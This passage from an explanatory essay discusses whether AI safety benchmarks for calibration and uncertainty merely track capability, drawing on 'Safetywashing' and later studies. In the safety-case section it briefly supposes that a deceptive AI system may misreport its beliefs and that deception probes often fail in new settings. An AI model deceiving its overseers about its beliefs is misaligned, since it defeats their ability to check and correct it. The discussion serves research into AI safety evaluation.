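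The result for RMS calibration error supports the view that the safety rationale was rescued. More accurate models were not reliably better calibrated, so calibration research can bring improvements that greater capability doesn't automatically bring. The TruthfulQA result supports this view less, because a higher score may mostly reflect a more capable model.

*Safetywashing* does not report results for semantic entropy or for AUROC as a measure of error detection. It also leaves out anomaly detection, the closest of its topics to spotting unfamiliar inputs, because that topic lacks well-established benchmarks. Its reasoning does apply to OATML's other measure, the average accuracy after a system declines its most uncertain questions. That measure also rises with overall accuracy, so it is a poor way to compare uncertainty estimates across models.

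### Replies to *Safetywashing*

Ren and colleagues summarised their findings in a post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, which drew several objections. One commenter pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety work, so capability and safety scores could correlate without any direct link. Choosing different models could therefore change the result, and someone could choose models that make a benchmark look better. A co-author agreed that the correlations aren't evidence of causation and depend on the models and capability tests used, but defended them as a practical starting point.

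Another commenter asked about the size of the differences between models. If the best model scores only one point higher than the worst, a developer gains little by advertising the improvement, even if the correlation is perfect. The same author agreed that low variation between models usually makes a benchmark less useful for safetywashing.

A later study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), found that such correlations can be unstable in R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised as harmless had a correlation with MMLU of 0.85 for the first nine models but only 0.16 for 20. R-Judge's main score had a correlation with MMLU of 0.76 for the same 20 models. Whether R-Judge seems to measure safety or capability therefore depends on the choice of score and models.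 Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and describe their analysis as exploratory.

*Safetywashing* has nevertheless influenced later audits. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examines how academic papers misrepresent AI capabilities, describes *Safetywashing*'s methodology as the most similar to its own.

### Why a correlation with capability is not decisive

A safety method can reduce harm even when safety is highly correlated with capability. Suppose three models, from least to most capable, make 30, 20 and 10 harmful errors per thousand answers, and an uncertainty check halves these to 15, 10 and 5. Capability and safety are perfectly correlated both with and without the check. The correlation compares models with one another, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding a safeguard to one of them.

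A successful safety technique could even create a correlation between safety and capability. If every new model used a good method for declining to answer doubtful questions, the most capable models would also tend to be the most cautious. In their post, Ren and colleagues call this the ideal, since safety would then improve along with capability.

Their main argument is that limited research effort should go to problems that will persist as models improve, with problems that will shrink left to capability researchers. This advice is reasonable for planning several years ahead, but it is less useful to a hospital using today's model, which may harm patients before a better one arrives.

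*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) defines safety benchmarks by the potential for harm they assess. By that definition, a more capable model can be less safe because it can help with dangerous tasks that a weaker model can't do. A test of factual errors could count as a safety test if those errors injure people, even if its scores correlate closely with capability.

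A low correlation with capability doesn't prove much either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A score based on coin tosses would have almost no correlation, but it would be worthless.

### Uncertainty signals in safety cases and benchmarks

If the rationale was rescued, uncertainty signals should eventually appear in the arguments developers use to justify deploying a system. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes one in which calibration has an essential role. It imagines AI systems that automate safety research and produce a thousand pages of technical material that people struggle to evaluate. The argument, which comes from Paul Christiano, has three conditions:

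1. Developers can find out what the system believes.
2. The system believes that its actions won't lead to bad outcomes.
3. The system is informed and calibrated well enough for people to rely on that belief.

Calibration research contributes to the third condition. The first condition is harder to meet, because a deceptive system may misreport its beliefs and probes for deception often fail in new settings. A model with excellent calibration on ordinary questions would therefore meet only part of what the argument requires.

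*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses "confidence" to mean how sure assessors can be that a safety case's argument is sound, rather than how confident the model is. A safety document can therefore discuss confidence at length without using any of the signals that uncertainty researchers have developed.

Safety benchmarks also make little use of the older research. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 test for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as fixed prompts designed to make a model misbehave. They put only five in the category that includes distribution shift and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, the problems that motivated much of the original work on uncertainty. Each benchmark appears in only one category, so some of the others may also touch on these problems.

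These papers describe possible safety arguments and published tests, so they don't show whether developers' safety frameworks or government institutes rely on uncertainty signals in practice. OpenAI's research with Kalai on abstention is closer to the case that the safety rationale was renamed, since it treats abstention mainly as a way to reduce factual errors.
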